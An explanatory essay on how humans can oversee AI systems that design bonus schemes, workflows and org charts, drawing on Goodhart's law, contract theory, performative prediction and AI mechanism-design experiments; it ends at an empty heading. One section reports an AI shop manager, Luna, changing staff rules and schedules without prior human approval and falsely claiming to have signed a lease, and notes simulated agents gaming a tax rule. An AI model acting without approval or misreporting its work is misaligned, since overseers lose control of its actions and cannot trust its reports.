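# Overseeing AI systems that design processes and organizations rather than perform tasks

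## What it means for an AI to design work rather than do it

Offices mostly use AI systems to do pieces of work, such as translating a manual, writing a program or answering a customer. An AI system can also produce a design, which is a set of rules, roles, incentives or steps that other people or systems will work under. For example, a manager who wants a faster warehouse can ask an AI system for a new picking procedure, a pay formula or an organization chart. An AI designer is an AI system whose output is a design. The people who work under the design are its participants, and so are any AI agents that do, meaning systems that act on their own over many steps. The overseer is the person or body that judges the design and can accept, change, halt or reverse it.

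An overseer can check finished work before anyone uses it, but can't observe a design's effects until people act on it. A bilingual editor can compare a translation with the original before it goes to print. A programmer can run a program on test cases, and although the tests will miss some bugs, the program does much the same thing on the test machine as it will for the customer. A bonus scheme has no effect until somebody reads it and changes how they work, so before then the overseer can review only the document and predictions about its effects.

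In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe part of this problem by placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts can verify success on a crisp task and agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks have unclear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. The researchers worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because a reviewer's approval is then weak evidence that the work is correct.

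Bowkis and colleagues write about AI systems that do safety research, so their argument applies only by loose analogy to workplace designs such as bonus schemes. A design can have a clear goal, such as keeping customer waits under two minutes, and still be hard to check, because the goal describes the workplace in the future and the overseer has only a written plan. Mistakes in workplace designs are easier to recover from, however. Bowkis and colleagues fear an error that nobody discovers until a dangerous AI is already in use. A firm that adopts a bad rota will often discover the problem and can often go back to the old one, though its staff will have worked under the bad rota in the meantime.

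### A support centre and three proposals

Take an invented company with a customer-support centre of 1,000 people. Customers' requests arrive as tickets; a worker picks one up, deals with it and marks it closed. Team leaders coach the workers and sort out whatever has gone wrong. Management wants lower costs and shorter waits, and asks an AI designer for ideas. It proposes:

- (a) a bonus for every ticket a worker closes;
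- (b) a leaner routing of tickets, so that workers spend less time idle between them;
- (c) the removal of the layer of team leaders.

Each proposal comes with a page of sensible reasons, and a human consultant might well have suggested the same things. The proposals are still hard to oversee because several steps lie between them and anything management cares about: the company has to adopt the design, participants respond to it, their responses produce outcomes, and somebody measures some of those outcomes.

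The overseer can examine the whole design, reading every word of the bonus formula and asking the AI designer to defend it. Adoption is harder to check. She can confirm that the company announced the scheme and reconfigured the software, but she may never learn that the night shift has quietly agreed to ignore part of it. Workers can ignore a rule about breaks more easily than routing software, which more or less enforces itself.

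Participants' responses are the hardest part to see. Under (a), some workers will speed up. Others may pick out the easy tickets, or close a ticket before the customer's problem has gone away, and the log will show solved and abandoned problems alike as "closed". Such responses can cancel a benefit that looked certain. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by economists, psychologists and computer scientists, gives an example from hiring in which AI tools that draft job advertisements led employers to post more of them, at lower quality, without improving the matches between employers and workers. That example involves a tool rather than a set of rules, but anyone who looked only at the drafts would have missed the result.

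The next stage is the outcomes, such as whether customers stay and whether experienced workers quit. The overseer sees these late and has trouble separating the design's effects from everything else that happened that quarter. For example, a faulty product update can double the number of tickets in the same month that the bonus starts. The last stage, measurement, is as visible as the design was, since the dashboard shows the exact number of tickets closed per hour. But that number is a proxy measure, a quantity that the company measures and rewards in place of what it wants, and paying people for it changes what it means. So the overseer sees the design document and the dashboard clearly, but has a poor view of the stages between them, where the design succeeds or fails.

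### Overseeing work that the overseer cannot fully judge

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when it creates a risk. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. This standard requires more than a signature, though in practice "human oversight" can mean little more than that. To intervene, people need both the understanding to notice that something is wrong and the power to change it, and those who have the responsibility without the power provide only an illusion of control.

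Their framework also separates kinds of oversight by speed. Real-time oversight is a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight is someone reviewing results in bulk over days or weeks, then changing the system or the task. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. Overseeing an AI that designs work depends almost entirely on systemic oversight, because the AI may produce only one bonus plan a year, and there may be nothing visibly wrong with the plan on the day it arrives.

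Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully judge. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making limited human supervision sufficient for training AI models, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes similar practical obstacles, in which the system works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

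Researchers have proposed several remedies. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling uses a hierarchy of learned evaluators ultimately based on human judgement. Process reward models grade the intermediate steps of reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* considers it too early to rank these methods for agents in real use, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

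Overseeing a design also requires forecasting how people will behave, however fast or skilled the overseer is. Even with unlimited time and a doctorate in labour economics, the support centre's overseer could only forecast what 1,000 people will do next quarter. Her forecasts would be better than a novice's, and a debate between two AI systems might improve them further.

### What the overseer can check in each kind of design

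How much she has to forecast depends on the kind of design. Proposal (b) is a workflow, a set of steps and who does each one, and it allows the most checking in advance. An analyst can use the arrival and handling times of last month's tickets to calculate how long customers would have waited under the new routing. She can also check that every type of ticket reaches someone trained to handle it. But the calculation is only valid if people keep working at the same speed once the gaps between tickets disappear.

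An incentive scheme such as (a) ties pay or some other reward to what people do. Its text states the payoffs, so anyone can work out what the scheme favours without running an experiment. A worker who closes six ten-minute tickets in an hour earns six bonuses, while a colleague who spends the hour on one difficult case earns one. A customer who has to write in twice about the same fault generates two bonuses. But no one can tell from the text how many workers will respond to these incentives, how soon, or how far pride in the job will hold them back.

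Proposal (c) changes the organizational structure, which determines who reports to whom and who may decide what. The overseer can check less of this proposal than of the others. She can add up the salaries saved and calculate that, if each team leader has fifteen people and each manager has ten team leaders, removing the team leaders leaves every manager with 150 direct reports. She can also look for decisions, such as approving an unusual refund, that no one would have the authority to make. But much of what team leaders do isn't on any organization chart. IndustryWeek's *Go and See Before You Restructure Around AI* (2026) advises managers to learn how information actually moves through a layer before they decide it is redundant. This is a practitioner's advice, not a research finding, but it is hard to dispute in this case. The team leaders are probably the people who would notice workers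 closing tickets too early, so adopting (c) along with (a) would remove the best way to tell whether (a) was working.

### Drafting a design and running one

In the support centre, the AI designer only drafts, and a manager decides whether to use the draft. Other systems implement their designs themselves and keep adjusting them, which changes the overseer's job considerably. *AI Behavioral Science* treats the division of decision rights between people and AI as one of the factors that jointly determine outcomes, along with the AI's role and how people respond.

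A small shop in San Francisco is an example of the second arrangement. Andon Labs, a company that experiments with businesses run by AI agents, put an agent called Luna in charge of it. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay and legal protection (Fortune, 2026). Luna watches the staff through the shop's security cameras. After seeing a worker on the phone during a slow hour, it wrote stricter phone rules into the employee handbook, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. *On Running a Real Business*, Luna's own account of the job, lists changes to employees' schedules among the decisions that no human approved beforehand. That account deserves some caution, since Luna also claimed to have signed the shop's lease, which PYMNTS notes legally required a human notary.

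The AI agent Luna wrote an attendance policy but then lost track of it, and the lateness it was meant to prevent continued. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after that, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The policy had gone unenforced for months, so the design failed at adoption, before anyone could learn whether it was a good one.

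Approving a draft covers only that text. If a system keeps adjusting its own rules, every adjustment is a new design, and the scheme in force in June may not be the one approved in January. Causes also become harder to trace. If the support centre's AI could reset the bonus every week, a jump in complaints in week nine might result from the rule set in week five.

### How far organizations have let AI go

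Much of the discussion of AI and organization charts in 2026 is about people reorganizing around AI, and executives and consultants still do the designing. In a survey of 11,749 people by the consulting firm BCG (2026), 57% said their organizations were redesigning whole workflows as part of introducing AI, up from 50% a year earlier. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Enterprise AI Scales Fast, but Structural Change Lags, Study Finds* describes another survey, in which only 30% of companies were redesigning key processes around AI, 37% were using it with minimal change to their operations, and 84% had not fundamentally redesigned roles. The two surveys used different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. None of these figures shows how often an AI system proposed the new process.

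An AI that coordinates work is performing a manager's task, even if its use changes the structure of the company. In a Korn Ferry survey of 15,000 professionals, about 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers in the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*). That figure does not isolate AI as the reason, and Goldman calls the AI-driven version "far from mainstream". Block, a payments company, has gone further than most. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cut 40% of the staff and some weeks later published an essay foreseeing the end of middle management (Munis, 2026). The company says it is in the early stages of the change (People Matters, *Block co-founder Jack Dorsey envisions AI replacing middle management in future workplace*). Dorsey expects AI to take over the coordinating that managers do, but he decided on the new shape of the company.

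Forecasts have been for much larger changes than this. In late 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by the end of 2026 one organization in five would use AI to flatten its structure and would cut more than half of its middle-management positions. *How AI-Native Companies Are Rebuilding the Management Function* (Meyer, 2026) repeats the prediction with approval. The date has arrived, but the Korn Ferry figure cannot confirm the prediction, since trimming a layer is a much smaller step than halving middle management. There is some reason to discount such predictions in general, because McKinsey (2026) found that headcount reductions over the past year were much smaller than respondents had expected a year earlier. Paul Cheek, a professor at MIT, is promoting an organization chart that AI would help to generate and that would change as AI agents are added and removed. He has built a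 prototype, but *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) reports that he has not yet found a company that has implemented one.

There is less evidence of AI shaping the designs themselves. In a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human-resources (HR) professionals by SHRM, an American HR association, 39% said their HR departments used AI. The most common use was recruiting, at 27% of organizations. SHRM puts the share using AI for organizational design near or below 5%, and much of that use may be drafting and formatting. Small organizations were more likely than large ones to use AI for organizational design. *HR Professionals Cautious About Using AI Tools for Pay Benchmarking* (Ervine, 2026) summarizes a survey by the pay-data company Payscale. In the previous six months, 12% of respondents had used AI to write a compensation philosophy, the statement of principles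 behind a pay system, and 8% had used it to recommend pay increases. The most common attitude to AI in pay benchmarking, at 28%, was hesitation about using any AI for pay decisions.

Few of these organizations could easily tell how well an AI-written design had worked. In the SHRM survey, 56% of respondents had no formal measure of whether their spending on AI was paying off.

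## How people's responses change what a design does

Suppose the AI designer justifies its ticket bonus with a year of the support centre's records, in which the teams that closed the most tickets also had the most satisfied customers. Even if the records are accurate, they may not predict the bonus's effects, because the company collected them while it paid nobody by the ticket. In the 1970s, two economists and a psychologist each warned against this kind of inference. They expected different problems, though people now quote their warnings almost interchangeably.

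### Old records and new rules

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticized the way governments compared policies. Their analysts fitted a statistical model to past data to estimate numbers for people's behaviour, such as the share of income that households spend. They then used the same numbers to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas objected that the numbers summarize decisions people made based on the policies they expected, so the numbers change when the policy does. For example, households facing a tax they know is temporary will mostly keep up their spending. The share of after-tax income they spend therefore rises immediately, and a forecast based on the old share will be wrong.

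Lucas accepted that the models of his day made good short-term forecasts, but he denied that this was any evidence that they could predict the effects of a different policy. By the same reasoning, a staffing model that predicts next week's ticket times almost perfectly has captured how salaried workers behave, and it could fail on the first day the bonus is offered.

Lucas thought analysts could still try to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule, with some hope of succeeding when the change is a rule that everyone has discussed and understood. People learn about unannounced, patternless changes only gradually, and he thought their responses to such changes unpredictable. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". He was writing about national economies, but by the same reasoning, if the support centre's AI reset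 the bonus every week without explanation, workers' responses would be hard to forecast as well as to trace.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, started from an observation rather than a theory. In the early 1970s central banks looked for the measure of the money supply that had tracked incomes and inflation most reliably, and made it their target. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry written in the first person, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

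Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the point with wedding rings. Ring sales in April may predict weddings in June and births a year or so later, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would still marry and have children. Steele considers Goodhart more pessimistic than Lucas, who thought that forecasts could be corrected by modeling people's reactions. *Goodhart's law* adds that authorities may overlook manipulation because they want to show they have met the targets they set, a motive shared by the manager who championed the ticket bonus.

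Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, claimed that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number corrupts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's sentence doesn't mention corruption of the activity. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found an example in the 1960s in American police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably hadn't committed, so the statistics improved while justice got worse. A case closer to the support centre is an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled and got quick, ineffective interviews.

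So the overseer has reason to expect, from Goodhart's remark, that ticket closures will stop tracking customer satisfaction, and to fear, from Campbell's, that the support itself may get worse. Lucas's argument applies even when there is no target and nobody cheats, and it would apply equally to the leaner routing in proposal (b).

A measure can also fail without anyone responding to it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms, and only the fourth requires people with goals of their own, such as workers who manoeuvre to raise their ticket counts. The simplest mechanism is luck. If skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in ticket counts, and a worker closes 20 more tickets than average, the best estimate is that skill accounts for only 10 of them. A manager who promotes the top closers is therefore partly promoting people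 who drew easy tickets. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any imperfect measure. The relationship between the measure and the goal can also break down at extremes that nobody has observed, such as twenty tickets an hour. Or management can break it by acting on the number directly, for instance with software that closes every ticket after two days without activity.

### Paying for one of two kinds of effort

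Economists model bonus schemes with a principal, who pays, and an agent, who works. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the principal cannot see the agent's choice of action and so can only pay for outcomes. The difficulty is getting people to make an effort, whereas in much of mechanism design it is getting them to report truthfully.

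Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered an agent with several kinds of work to do, some harder to measure than others. In the support centre, let a₁ be the effort a worker puts into closing tickets, which the company measures, and a₂ the effort put into solving the customer's problem and helping colleagues, which it doesn't measure. Both count only effort beyond the minimum needed to keep the job. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the random noise and dislike of risk in their full model.

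Effort costs the worker ½(a₁² + a₂²) + 0.5·a₁·a₂. The last term makes the two kinds of effort compete, because the more a worker does of one, the more tiring the other becomes. The company pays a bonus b for each unit of a₁. Nobody pays for a₂, but the worker cares about doing the job properly, and that is worth 1 to her per unit. She therefore chooses a₁ and a₂ to maximize

b·a₁ + a₂ − ½(a₁² + a₂²) − 0.5·a₁·a₂.

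At the best choice, one more unit of either effort brings in exactly what it costs:

- b = a₁ + 0.5·a₂
- 1 = a₂ + 0.5·a₁

Solving the two equations gives a₁ = (b − 0.5)/0.75 and a₂ = (1 − 0.5b)/0.75, for bonuses between 0.5 and 2. Outside that range, the formulas would make one of the efforts negative, so that effort stays at zero. Suppose a unit of a₂ is worth three times as much to the company as a unit of a₁, so the value of her work is a₁ + 3·a₂.

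| Bonus b | Measured effort a₁ | Unmeasured effort a₂ | Value to the company | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

As the bonus rises from 0.5 to 2, measured output on the dashboard keeps rising, from 0 to 2, while value falls from 3 to 2. The worker also works harder, with the cost of her effort rising from 0.5 to 2, so the bonus appears to motivate people. Above 2, she only closes tickets and value starts to rise again, but the company would need a bonus of 3, and would pay 9 in bonuses, to get value back to 3.

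The result depends on how strongly the two efforts compete (c, here 0.5) and how much a unit of a₂ is worth (v, here 3). Each extra unit of bonus changes value by (1 − cv)/(1 − c²), so the bonus does harm when cv is greater than 1. With c at 0.5, the bonus would have helped if v had been below 2. If the two efforts hadn't competed at all, it would have helped whatever v was. The overseer can't work out c or v from the bonus formula or the dashboard, though experienced team leaders might have a fair idea of both.

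Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even for work they could partly measure. Weak incentives can be the best option when important work goes unmeasured. They also suggested dividing jobs by how measurable the work is. The support centre could pay one group by the ticket to reset passwords and pay another group a salary to handle difficult faults.

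### A bank's sales targets and a glass company's piece rate

The model leaves out an easier option for the worker, raising the number without doing the work. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews research on the difference between gaming and genuine improvement. A student can raise her class rank by studying or by moving to a weaker school, but only studying makes her a better candidate. A support worker can close more tickets by learning the product or by closing them early. Software agents in a simulated economy have also learned to game a tax schedule written by an AI.

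Wells Fargo, a large American bank, set its branch staff demanding targets for selling accounts and other products. In its 2016 consent order, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described employees opening accounts without customers' consent and moving customers' money into them to make them look real. The bank's analysis, which the order cites, found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorized. Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties that year to the Bureau, another federal regulator and the city and county of Los Angeles. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations, and admitted that the problem dated back to 2002.

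The bank had treated much of this as the misconduct of individuals and dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years. But a 2017 investigation by its independent directors blamed the sales culture and the system of performance management. They also reported that as the targets rose, customers put money into a smaller share of the new accounts. That share was available while the sales figures still looked excellent, and it was harder to fake because it depended on what customers did. The bank abandoned its product sales goals in 2016, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the false accounts the targets caused.

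Strong incentives worked at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from hourly wages to pay per windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Edward Lazear (2000) followed about 3,000 workers over 19 months and found that output per worker rose by 44% and profits also rose. About half of the increase in output came from the same people working faster, and most of the rest from the company attracting and keeping faster workers.

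An installer who rushes can fit a windscreen badly, just as a support worker who rushes can close a ticket badly. But a badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon afterwards, and Safelite knew who had installed it. That person had to replace it in unpaid time and pay for the glass. This gave installers a financial reason to work carefully, so the piece rate no longer encouraged them to neglect quality. The support centre could copy part of this by returning every reopened ticket, unpaid, to whoever closed it. That would discourage early closing, but workers would still have no reward for helping a colleague, and some dissatisfied customers leave without writing in again.

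### Workers who respond to one another

A bonus that looks strong for each worker separately can be weak for a group. In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul (2005) studied 142 fruit pickers on a British farm that changed its pay scheme midway through the 2002 season. At first, a worker's hourly pay was a set wage multiplied by her picking speed and divided by the average speed in the field that day. Someone who picked faster earned more, but she also raised the average, which cut everyone else's pay. If everyone slowed down by the same proportion, their hourly pay stayed the same.

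The farm then switched to an ordinary piece rate, a price per kilogram that didn't depend on the day's average. Picking rose from about 5 to about 8 kilograms an hour, and after allowing for other factors, the researchers put the average worker's gain at 50% or more. This was a before-and-after comparison on one farm, so something else could also have changed, but the details support their explanation. Under the relative scheme, workers picked more slowly when more of their friends were in the field. They stopped holding back when they picked a fruit whose plants were tall enough to hide them from one another, which suggests that they had acted not only out of kindness but also because others could see them and perhaps retaliate.

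An analyst who considered each self-interested picker separately would have expected the relative scheme to make pickers compete hard. The AI designer could make the same mistake by proposing a bonus for workers who beat the support centre's average. The workers sit together and share a break room, and a night shift of 15 is small enough to agree on a pace, although 1,000 people may be too many.

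### Refitting a rule to the behaviour it causes

The company needn't get the design right the first time. It can introduce a rule, collect new records, fit a better rule to them and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses where this process leads. It writes θ for the rule in use and D(θ) for the distribution of the data people produce under that rule. A performative effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by a rule or prediction fitted to their earlier behaviour. Without such effects, D(θ) is the same for every θ and ordinary statistics is enough.

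People's responses can change what a design does even when no one is trying to game it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, meaning how badly rule θ does on a piece of data z. Two kinds of rule are then worth distinguishing:

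- An *optimal* rule has the lowest average loss when each rule is judged on the data that it would itself produce.
- A *stable* rule has the lowest average loss on the data it is producing now, so refitting returns the same rule.

In the support centre, for example, the company offers each worker θ hours of coaching a week, up to one hour. Workers take coaching as seriously as the company does, so their attention to it is z = 0.75θ. The benefit is θz − ½θ². An analyst who treats last quarter's attention as fixed calculates that the best amount of coaching is θ = z. Starting from a full hour, she sees attention of 0.75 and recommends 0.75 hours. Attention then drops to 0.56, so she recommends 0.56 hours, then 0.42 the next quarter, and so on towards zero.

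Each of these cuts is correct for the data she has. But once attention has adjusted, the benefit is 0.25θ², so it falls from 0.25 to 0.14 to 0.08 and eventually to zero. The rule is stable at zero because everyone ignores coaching, so offering any would have no benefit, and each new review will confirm this. The best rule was the full hour they started with. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) uses a version of this arithmetic to prove that the only stable rule can be the worst one available.

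Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting settles on a single stable rule if ε < γ/β. ε is the most that the data can shift when the rule moves by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from the best rule, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the rule or the data change. When the condition holds, each refit reduces the distance to the stable rule to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. In the coaching example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so the distance shrinks by a quarter each time.

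If people react too strongly, refitting may never reach a stable result. Suppose the support centre publishes a forecast that Tuesday mornings are quiet, and everyone calls on Tuesday morning. The centre corrects the forecast to "busy", everyone stays away, and the next correction starts the cycle again.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, stable and optimal rules are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L caps how fast the loss changes with the data. When people barely respond, ε is small and a stable rule is nearly optimal. But Miller and colleagues point out that this limit can be too loose to be informative. In the coaching example, the limit is 1.5 hours, while the possible rules span only one hour.

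This matters for oversight because stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, an analyst can confirm that a rule is stable from the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal she has to know how people would behave under other rules. A quarterly review of whether a scheme still fits the current numbers tests its stability, so a bad scheme can pass for years.

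### After the rule is gone

The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory, so the same rule always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, found a case where this was false. They observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks and counted the parents who collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

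Late arrivals at the six centres rose and settled at about twice their earlier level. The centres abolished the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate until the study ended four weeks later. Lateness at the four comparison centres hardly changed throughout.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teachers' extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and that the fine turned it into a service with a low price. They also suggest that parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst was three dollars. Either would explain why abolishing the fine didn't help, since parents could not unlearn what they now knew. A much larger fine might well have reduced lateness, and four weeks without the fine is too short to tell whether the old habits would eventually have returned.

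In the multitask example, the worker's own motivation to do the job properly stayed at 1 however much the company paid for closing tickets. If she concluded from a ticket bonus that the company really wanted closed tickets, her motivation could fall, and it might not recover if the company withdrew the bonus.

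## How AI systems have designed rules for people, and what human tests showed

An AI system that designs rules can test thousands of versions of a rule on simulated people, then try the best-scoring one on real participants. Since 2020, a few research teams have done this for taxes and for ways of sharing money. Economists call such rules mechanisms because they turn what people report or do into outcomes and payments. The human tests were online games that strangers played for small sums, which is very different from working in a support centre, but they show something about how people respond to rules designed by software.

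### A tax schedule learned from artificial workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small video-game economy in which four artificial workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns about twice as much per house as the least skilled. A program called the planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets ten times in each game, and the workers share the revenue equally.

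The workers and the planner both improve by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that raise its score. A worker's score rises with the coins it holds and falls with the labour it does. The planner's score is the workers' total income multiplied by a measure of how equally they share it. Training the planner against workers with fixed habits would repeat the mistake Lucas criticized, so the researchers trained both at once. This is unstable because each side's best choices change when the other side changes its behaviour, so the researchers first let the workers practise without taxes, then gradually raised the highest permitted tax rate from 10% to 100%.

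The planner's tax schedule scored 16% higher than the strongest alternative, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that derives tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. Compared with no taxes, the planner's schedule raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%.

The workers also learned, without being programmed to, to avoid tax by alternating between periods of high and low income. This saves money when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins in a period and 20% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax, but one who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 70. The 16% gain already includes the effect of this avoidance.

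But that gain was among artificial workers. For a test with people, the researchers recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They removed trading, because no interface they tried was usable enough, and divided the income thresholds for the tax brackets by three, because people earned less than the artificial workers had. In the first batch of games, with 58 participants, the AI schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on the measure used in training, and its only statistically clear win was over having no taxes. In a second batch, with 57 participants, it beat every alternative, but on a different measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

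Some people also blocked others from reaching the wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the artificial workers had not done. In a revised version of the paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) argue that their method escapes Lucas's criticism because the workers adapt to each new tax. The artificial workers do adapt, but the blocking shows that people may adapt differently. The revised version leaves out the human experiment and reports a gain over the Saez formula of 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten.

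*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review that one of the tax researchers co-wrote, calls the human results "somewhat equivocal". It also points out that the learned tax rates were above 50% at every income level and highest, at up to 80%, for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider.

Zheng and colleagues declined to endorse the schedule for the real economy in 2020, and in 2021 they wrote that their results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to business closures and subsidies during the pandemic. They fitted their simulation to American data, but they evaluated the policies inside that simulation and called their work "descriptive, not normative".

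### Learning from recorded human play

Another approach is to make the software imitate people. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, did this at the AI company DeepMind with an investment game for four players. In each round, one player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

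For example, suppose the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, while the others have 4 coins each and put in all of them. The fund is 17 coins, which grows to 27.2. Three simple rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins put in ("libertarian") | 8 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in ("liberal egalitarian") | 3.9 | 7.8 |

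Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, players can keep their own coins and still receive a share of what others contribute. Contributions under this rule fell over time. The libertarian rule preserves the inequality players started with. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.9, so she would have done better to keep them.

To find a better rule, the researchers first collected about 4,000 records of people in Britain and the United States playing under various rules. This step can introduce errors if those people differ from the ones who will live under the new rule. Nobody can record how people behave under a rule that doesn't exist yet, which is a harder problem. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because designers need a good model of people to find the rule but need the rule to train the model. They also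 warn that people who know what the records are for may try to influence the result. For instance, support workers might slow down while their company collects data for a new bonus.

The researchers then trained neural networks to predict each player's next contribution from the game so far. These virtual players also voted between pairs of rules using a simple formula, which made them more likely to vote for a rule the more it had paid them relative to their starting coins. The virtual players can fail to imitate people when a new rule pushes a whole group into a pattern absent from the records. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to the telephone, which spread suddenly once enough people had one.

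In the third step, another network learned to divide the fund to win as many virtual votes as possible against a fixed rival. This kind of search favours anything that raises the score, including flaws in the virtual players, so it can produce a rule that depends on behaviour no real person would show.

Finally, new people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted between them. A human test can reveal errors from the earlier steps, but only if they show up within the game and in comparison with the rivals the researchers chose. The researchers can add the new records to the old ones and repeat the process. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method that starts from a random rule and relies on this repetition. After about seven rounds, it produced a rule that was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

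### What the players voted for

Each participant played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted on which to play under again for money. A rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so players had good reason to vote for the rule they preferred. In tests with 2,508 people, the AI's learned rule received 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

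The last of these results depended on how unequal the players' starting coins were. When everyone started with 10 coins, the learned rule won 64.5% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the two most unequal settings it won 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie. The virtual players had given it between 51% and 52% of votes in all five settings. Their votes correctly predicted that it would win overall but missed most of the variation between settings, even allowing for chance.

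Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule pays people roughly according to the fraction of their own coins they put in, but it gives almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the network no memory, so its payments depend only on the current round, which let them draw the whole rule as a chart.

They also trained a rule on artificial players who maximized their own winnings, much as the workers in the tax study did. When the players started with unequal amounts, this rule paid the three poorer players and neglected the richer one. When real people played under it, the richer players soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less. Among 736 new participants, 57% preferred the rule trained on artificial players that imitated people. The two rules did about equally well when everyone started with the same amount, so in this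 game the human records seem to have mattered mainly when the starting amounts were unequal.

In another test, 61 experienced players trained for up to an hour to divide the fund themselves, and earned £2 for each vote they won. The AI's rule still won 63% of the votes against them. But they had practised on only three full games, while the network had trained on about ten million simulated ones, so people with more practice might have done better.

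### Whether winning a vote makes a rule fair

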